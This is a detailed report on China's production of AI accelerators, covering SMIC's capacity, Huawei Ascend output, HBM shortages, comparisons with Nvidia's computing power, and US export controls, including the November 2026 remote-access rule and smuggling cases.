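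SMIC has no trouble filling its factories. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was a record $3.19 billion, up 33.9% from a year earlier, with a gross margin of 29.9%. Chinese customers supplied 90.8% of that revenue. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until at least mid-2028, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

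These results are weak evidence about accelerators, though, because the AI-related products that Zhao singled out were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which surround the processors in a data centre. Smartphones fell from 21.5% of SMIC's wafer revenue to 14.3% in a year. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note from the Chinese broker Everbright Securities, reports that SMIC moved capacity from phones towards power-management chips and specialty memory, so the fall is not good evidence that the wafers went to Ascend or Cambricon.

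SMIC breaks down its revenue by application, wafer size and region, but not by process node, so outsiders can't observe how many advanced wafers it makes, what share of the dies work, how it divides the wafers among customers, or whether it makes a profit on them.

### China's own lithography machines

For now, SMIC depends on DUV machines from ASML. Patel and colleagues note that the NXT:1980, which ASML could still sell to China when they wrote, can make 7 nm chips. Tighter export controls would make a Chinese replacement more urgent.

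In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the kind with water under the lens, according to a source quoted in The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Mass production here means about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* lists SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as the first customers for the Chinese machines.

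The machines may not be entirely Chinese either. SMIC and Huawei are testing one that the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng helped develop. According to a Financial Times investigation described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), its lenses come from Zeiss of Germany, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The investigation also found that Huawei was funding the suppliers and persuading factories to try their tools.

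SMEE, the best-known Chinese lithography company, says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines. But its latest model is a dry machine, without the water used in immersion machines, so it can't print lines as fine as they can.

EUV is much harder because air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype that generates EUV light but hasn't produced a working chip. According to Asia Times, Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* identifies precision optics as a major obstacle.

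The light source is another obstacle. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV source, with a claimed 90% of its parts from China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. The light sources in ASML's production machines produce about 250 watts or more. With the same optics and film, a 15-watt source would need around 17 times as long for each exposure as a 250-watt one.

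*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They could be right even if a first working chip appears in 2030, since a prototype that makes a few chips is far from a machine that runs reliably all day in a factory. One of the experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalls the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine that, as far as he knows, never reached mass production.

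Without EUV, SMIC can still shrink its circuits, but each step gets harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on more of the wiring layers. They expect that step to take longer, cost more, and leave less room for error than the move from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade. By then, TSMC plans to be making 1.4 nm chips.

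## Huawei's Ascend chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-selling Chinese accelerators. SMIC can probably make enough dies for them, but each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies have barely begun to make.

### From die to finished accelerator

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, has two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight 16 GB stacks of HBM. The older 910B has one logic die and four stacks. A memory factory makes each stack by thinning dies of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers), piling them up and connecting the layers with vertical wires. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections.

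A packaging fault is especially wasteful because it ruins working parts. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work, so each working 910C uses an average of 2.5 dies and ten memory stacks. Epoch still considers packaging a Chinese strength because firms such as JCET have packaged chips for foreign companies for decades.

### Dies and memory from abroad

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei violated US export controls by obtaining more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC's factories, even after losing TSMC as a supplier. Huawei bought the dies through Sophgo, a Chinese company that Epoch AI describes as a shell. Blablová and Rahman report that TSMC has since stopped shipping to Sophgo and maintains that it obeyed the rules.

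Those dies could account for nearly all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and they projected that it would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. That many accelerators need 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, or 2.5 to 2.8 million if one package in five fails. Patel and colleagues think SMIC made some of the dies. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suspects that SMIC may have made few or none. Huawei's output in those years is therefore weak evidence that SMIC can make large dies in quantity.

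Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls on it took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the last month before the deadline. It had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, so it had reason to look for other buyers.

Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if Huawei got every stack and no package failed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80%, or 10.4 million. The accelerators it made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of those, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million would supply about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch raises this to 430,000 because Huawei may have used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Either way, Epoch expects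 the stockpile to run out in 2026.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from under 200,000 to about 800,000. The lowest comes from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that all of China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of the other figures cover only one model. Bloomberg reported a plan for 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The same plan mentioned up to 1.6 million dies, a figure easily mistaken for finished accelerators. Tom's Hardware reported a 2026 target of 750,000, but only for a newer model, the 950PR.

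The best check is the market research firm IDC's count of actual shipments. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | all Chinese AI chips, forecast | – | 200,000 | – |
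| Blablová and Rahman | reported 910B output, then a target for the 910B and 910C | 200,000 | 400,000 | – |
| Bloomberg | 910Cs only, planned | – | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | 950PRs only, planned | – | – | 750,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | all Ascends, forecast from 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 | 300,000 without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | all Ascends, median estimate | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
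| IDC | shipments in China, first half of the year only | – | just over 300,000 | 572,000 |

If IDC's count is right, Huawei passed the Commerce Department's figure for all of China within six months. The count is also consistent with a full-year total of about 800,000 if shipments sped up in the second half. McGuire attributes a much lower 2025 forecast of 200,000–300,000 to Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, but that conflicts with the 805,000 SemiAnalysis published.

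Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was too low, since Huawei shipped almost twice their full-year figure by June. They assumed Huawei would have to rely on Chinese HBM, but it still had some foreign memory and had designed an accelerator that probably doesn't need HBM at all. Huawei would have to ship another 928,000 in the second half to reach Epoch's figure of 1.5 million for the year, which matches one the Wall Street Journal reported.

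Huawei's own announcements provide a rougher check. In September 2026 it said that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its supernodes, which are large groups of accelerators with fast links between them. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says these contained 910Cs. At 384 accelerators each, they would hold at least 384,000 in total, which is plausible. 董 (2026) says in *华为全联接大会* that they were the newer Ascend 950 supernodes. The version that Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 accelerators, so a thousand of them would use up nearly all the 950s that Epoch expects for the whole year, which makes TechNode's account easier to believe.

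### The 950PR and 950DT

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions that use the same logic dies but different memory. The dies are smaller than the 910C's, probably to improve SMIC's yield.

The two versions suit different stages of running a model. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes many words of the user's prompt at once, so the accelerator does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer piece by piece and has to read its parameters again for each piece. If that means reading 80 GB each time, a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second allows 20 readings a second, while 4 terabytes a second allows 50. One reading can serve many users at once, but more bandwidth still helps.

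The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 GB of memory. Its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's. It was in mass production by early 2026. In a picture that supposedly shows the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces in volume. The 950DT, for decode and training, has up to 144 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Huawei scheduled it for the fourth quarter of 2026.

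Huawei describes the memory in the 950 as its own HBM, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). It may have designed the memory, but it hasn't said who manufactures it. Downing (2026) noted in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026.

Epoch's estimate for 2026 depends on four sources of memory:

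| Accelerator | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, possibly from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these accelerators would use Chinese HBM, and even that now looks optimistic because CXMT has started so late. Without that 16%, the total would be about 1.26 million.

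Huawei also lost some performance by using smaller dies. The US government rates accelerators by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each number they process. The 910C does about 750 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 12,000. The 950 does 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 8,000. McGuire takes this drop as a sign that SMIC is struggling. But the 910C can't process 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, so the 950 may be about a third faster for a lab that uses them.

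### CXMT's progress

CXMT is good at ordinary memory. It had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier. HBM is harder to make because every layer of the stack has to work.

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that then accounted for most HBM revenue worldwide. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that by late October the company had sent samples to several Chinese accelerator designers and expected limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. Samsung was already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

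If a stack has eight layers and each is equally likely to fail, a yield of 25% means that each layer works about 84% of the time. For SK Hynix, the figure would be about 96%. Matching that would let CXMT nearly triple its output from the same wafers.

CXMT is going ahead with HBM despite the waste because its customers are desperate for it. Reuters' sources said HBM costs several times more through unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their accelerator prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. But CXMT also has a reason to hold back, because every wafer it moves to HBM, where most of the output fails, is one it can't use for ordinary DRAM, which already sells well. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about seven times what it had been a year earlier, partly because of a shortage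 of ordinary DRAM.

Beijing seems to agree that HBM is the bottleneck. In 2025 trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but, according to Patel and colleagues, didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Total computing power

Counting accelerators makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million in 2026, about four times Huawei's 1.5 million. To compare their computing power, Epoch converts both totals into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Huawei's 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100 and its 950 as about 0.5. Huawei's accelerators come to 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, 26 times as many. Even at the optimistic end of Epoch's range, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's total. The real gap is probably wider, because these figures use peak speeds and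 Huawei's software is less mature.

The gap between the United States and China is smaller, partly because Nvidia sells to the whole world, including China. Wang, Parrack and Alexander estimate that the United States has seven to ten times as much total compute as China. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that the United States controlled more than 70% of the world's installed computing power. According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026. Its share of the Chinese market fell to 34%, still ahead of Huawei's 28%. Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together had another 19%.

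IDC doesn't say which Nvidia products it counted. If they were all H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, their computing power would equal that of a little over 100,000 H100s. If they were all H200s, it would equal that of about 678,000. Huawei's shipments in the same period equaled roughly 340,000 H100s, assuming the mix of models that Epoch expects for the year. So Nvidia may have supplied China with anywhere from a third as much computing power as Huawei did to twice as much.

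Zhang, writing in China's state-run Global Times, cites another comparison in which American companies supplied 94% of the world's AI chips in early 2026 and Chinese companies 6%. Those figures appear to be shares of sales revenue. China's share of the computing power is probably lower, since Nvidia's accelerators do more arithmetic per dollar.

Huawei's output is also a poor measure of the chips Chinese labs had available for training in the past. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers trained over 90% of them on Western hardware.

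### The argument that Huawei can't catch up

McGuire wrote his analysis after the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Supporters of the sales argued that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, so controls would do little good. McGuire opposes the sales. He argues that Huawei is falling further behind on quality and can't make up for it with quantity.

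He compares the quality of the two companies' chips using their published plans. Nvidia's best accelerator was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He assumes that Huawei makes 400,000 accelerators in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and doubles all three figures in a second scenario. He assumes that Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year, from 4.5 million accelerators in 2025 to about 10 million in 2027. Even in the second scenario, Huawei's computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

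His lower scenario now looks too low, because Huawei shipped more than half a million accelerators in six months. But this barely affects his conclusion. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between his two scenarios, and at that number Huawei would still have less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

Epoch goes further by asking what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, without the stockpile, smuggling or slower memory. It assumes that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, while Huawei's share of the output falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. Nvidia's lead is then its advantage in usable memory multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

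| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100 equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output. By then the memory shortage would have eased considerably, but Nvidia's accelerators would have improved much faster than Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

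Epoch offers a rougher and deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, about a sixth of what Nvidia makes in 2028. Epoch had to guess the specifications of the accelerator Huawei would be selling in 2030.

Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, its name for stacking logic dies on top of one another. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, using dies no better than 5 nm. The first Ascend with stacked logic isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack dies made on a 1.6 nm process. Yield is a serious obstacle. Epoch calculates that if 70% of phone processors work, only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would, and only about 1% of stacked pairs. Testing the dies first and stacking only the good ones could avoid much of this loss,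 but such large dies would still be expensive.

### The case for a faster catch-up

In September 2026 Huawei moved its schedule forward. It now plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029. Huawei says both versions of the 960 will be twice as fast as the 950. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the 960DT will have 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, which is more bandwidth than Nvidia's B300.

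An earlier release won't necessarily give China more computing power, though. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT, but its maximum memory is also twice as large. If memory supply is the limit, Huawei can make only half as many accelerators, and total computing power stays the same. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

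Past progress is more encouraging for Huawei. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western accelerator was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025. Over the same period, memory bandwidth grew by about 24% a year in Chinese accelerators and 13% in others. But the 910C, the Chinese accelerator in their 2025 comparison, used TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the trend may not continue now that Huawei has to use Chinese parts.

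*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, makes a broader case based on simultaneous advances in chip design, manufacturing tools and memory, including a new generation of DRAM from CXMT. It cites Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert who calls the momentum "unstoppable", and Liu Gang, an economist who is more cautious and says that advanced manufacturing still lags.

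Huawei is also more competitive at running models than at raw arithmetic. Epoch guesses that a 950DT, which has half the memory bandwidth of a B300, will cost about $20,000, also half as much. A company that mainly needs bandwidth would therefore get about the same value from either. Huawei also connects more accelerators in one high-speed group, 384 compared with Nvidia's 72, and plans groups of 8,192. Larger groups can compensate for weaker chips on some tasks, but communication between distant chips slows as the groups grow.

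The fastest way to catch up would be a sudden improvement in the supply of memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that, with enough HBM, SMIC could have made dies for over five million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.8 million H100 equivalents, or a sixth of Nvidia's output for the year. It would take 40 million stacks of HBM, 20 times what they expected CXMT to make.

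## US export controls and the ways around them

American export controls are one reason SMIC has no EUV machines and Huawei is short of HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. A company needs a BIS licence to send a controlled product to China, and BIS normally refuses licences for the best accelerators. The rules also cover many products made outside the United States, because chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and software.

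### How BIS scores a chip

The first broad rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), introduced a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. BIS now calls this score total processing performance (TPP) and measures speed in trillions of operations a second. Huawei's 910C scores about 12,000. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is similar whichever length the maker advertises. In the rule's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second both score 4,800.

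Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, does 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

Since 2023 BIS has also used performance density, TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the limit. The H20's die measures about 814 mm², so its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9.

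| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | blocked since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.4 | blocked since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.4 | legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | legal without a licence until April 2025 |
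| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | blocked |

### From the A800 to the H20

The 2022 rule covered chips that both had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals. Slow links hurt most when thousands of chips train one model together, but good programmers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while they wait for data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

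A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test with a simpler one that left out the links. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ruled out the A800 and H800. Weaker chips also needed one if their performance density was high enough. For a chip with the H20's density, the limit was a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's was 2,368. The rule also covered sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, so they couldn't avoid it by taking delivery abroad.

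The new test did not measure memory. The H20 does about a seventh as much arithmetic as the H100, which makes it a poor chip for training, but its memory is almost a fifth faster, which matters more than arithmetic when a model is writing an answer. BIS had therefore blocked the best training chips but left China a very good chip for running models. Reasoning models soon made the H20 more valuable because they generate so much text.

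### Memory, tools and foundries

In December 2024 BIS added controls on HBM and on more of the equipment for making advanced chips. The memory rule covers any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 mm², or about 7 per square millimetre, and even much older HBM exceeds the limit. Chinese buyers had about a month to stock up before the rule took full effect. The equipment rules also left a gap, because ASML could still sell China some of its DUV machines.

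BIS published two more rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One was a response to Huawei obtaining dies from TSMC through Sophgo. It required foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nm or below was a controlled AI chip, unless BIS had approved the designer or a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit allows a die of up to about 280 mm² on TSMC's N6 process, so Chinese designers could still have modest accelerators made in Taiwan.

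The other was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to AI chips and put export controls on the parameters of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

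By then Beijing had turned against the H20. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over supposed security flaws, which Nvidia denied, and then urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. In September, according to the Financial Times, regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

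Washington then offered much better chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the near-automatic refusal of licences for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have chosen the limit to fit it. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculated that this kind of change would cut the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Dividing the TPP of Nvidia's B300, about 56,000, by the H20's gives the first ratio, and dividing it by the H200's gives the second. The B300 reaches that TPP on 4-bit numbers, which labs use more for running models than for training them. On 16-bit numbers it is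 only a little more than twice as fast as the H200.

Under the licences, China can receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers have received. The exports must not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory has to test samples in the United States before the chips are exported. The buyer has to control who can use the chips remotely. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year.

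Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s weren't permitted, and two weeks later that the government had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Sales then recovered somewhat, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026, still 44% fewer than a year earlier.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He was referring to advanced accelerators, and Nvidia was selling almost none there at the time. IDC's figure of 34% for early 2026 covers all data-centre AI chips. Neither figure measures how much computing power China lost. Shipments fell 44% from about 1.2 million chips, but one H200 does as much arithmetic as nearly seven H20s. If the earlier shipments were all H20s, fewer than 100,000 H200s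 among the later ones would have kept total computing power unchanged.

### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese lab could legally use almost any Nvidia chip as long as it was in another country and someone else owned it. This was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

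An interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment, changed that on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is the combined TPP of about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The threshold is low by the standards of a large lab, since 758 H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would need eight months to do the computation behind DeepSeek's R1.

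Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that the limit treats linked data centres as one. An operator therefore can't stay below it by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. A lab could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would work for small experiments or for serving customers, but not for a single large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

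Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption could help ByteDance run TikTok, but it might be hard to police, because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model.

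The rule also requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a Chinese design isn't an AI chip, and it formally repeals most of the AI diffusion rule.

The rule was also unusual in that, according to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it.

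### Early effects on Chinese chip designers

Within a day, the foundry provisions led TSMC to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carried a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Affected designers can generally still use 28 nm and 40 nm processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung also reportedly suspended some shipments.

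The January 2025 rule had allowed more than many people realised. One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November. TSMC used to measure such designs itself to check that they fell below the limits, but it can no longer rely on those checks for affected customers. The US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no company from mainland China. TSMC will also look into customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, which should make it harder to repeat what Sophgo did.

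Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that the rule threatens chips for products unrelated to AI, including phones, televisions and cars. If Chinese phone companies lose access to TSMC, they will have to compete with Huawei and Cambricon for SMIC's 7 nm wafers. The rule, which is aimed at accelerators made in Taiwan, could then also reduce the number made in China.

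The rental provisions may have affected labs just as quickly, though the evidence is thin. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that Moonshot gave up a contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia and that Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model.

### Stockpiling

Chinese companies have bought heavily whenever they expected a new rule. BIS said it imposed its 2022 controls almost immediately partly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. But the A800 and H800 then stayed legal for a year. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Those A800s would equal about 32,000 H100s. Most of the rest was due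 in 2024, but the October 2023 rule blocked those deliveries.

The stockpile of HBM was far more valuable, since it was enough to make Huawei accelerators equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. But stockpiles run out, and chips bought in 2023 help less each year as the frontier advances.

### Smuggling

A smuggler typically sets up or recruits a company in a country that can buy the chips legally, lies about who will use them, and sends them on to China. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in California with shipping Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, describes this case and a larger one. In the larger case, police arrested the owner of a California server company in October 2026, and the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China with false paperwork.

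Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are rough. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many H100s would have about 70% as much computing power as the 507,000 Ascend chips that Huawei is thought to have shipped that year. *5G CATS* repeats an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At about $500,000 for a server with eight B200s, roughly the Chinese price that the Financial Times reported that summer, $1 billion would buy 16,000 B200s, equivalent in computing power to about 36,000 H100s. Four quarters at that rate would add up to the equivalent of about 146,000 H100s.

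BIS has trouble keeping chips from reaching forbidden destinations because it is small and the trade is spread over many companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few big distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia is responsible for what a reseller does only if Nvidia knew the chips were going somewhere forbidden or ignored clear warning signs that they were.

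Inspections can fail too. In a 2026 case against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a data centre with dummy servers bearing serial-number stickers after sending the real ones to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as a local lawyer's assistant during the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 200 km away. Software can add a delay, making the chip seem farther away, but it can't speed up the signal, so a chip in Shanghai couldn't appear to be in Singapore.

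### Renting abroad, and the Megaspeed investigation

Renting was the easiest of the three workarounds because it was legal and gave Chinese labs the newest chips. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on computing outside China. No reliable total exists for all Chinese companies. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip, Moonshot's reported $150 million contract would have paid for about 4,300 Blackwell Ultra chips for a year. For 16-bit arithmetic, they have about as much computing power as 10,000 H100s. Measured by TPP, which takes into account the chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic, their combined computing power is about 20 times the new threshold.

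Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products since 2023, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating too. Megaspeed said it obeyed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no sign that chips had been diverted. In November 2026 Stan still described the matter as something US officials suspected.

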